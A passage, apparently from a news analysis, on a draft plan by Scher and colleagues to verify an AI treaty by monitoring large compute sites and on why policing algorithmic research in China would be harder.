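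Satellites can find a large data centre and intelligence agencies can trace chip sales, but neither method shows whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues would therefore require monitoring of any site with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would need continuous physical access until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. The plan is far more intrusive than anything China has accepted in AI, but it addresses the right problem, which is detecting violations. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors would be looking for something large and expensive.

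Research would be much harder to police, since a few people can develop a better algorithm without a large data centre. To police it, the draft relies on legal bans, interviews, whistleblowers and other methods. A Chinese engineer who answered an inspector's questions honestly could be prosecuted under the secrecy law, so interviews would be of little use unless Beijing first exempted them from the law and engineers trusted the exemption.
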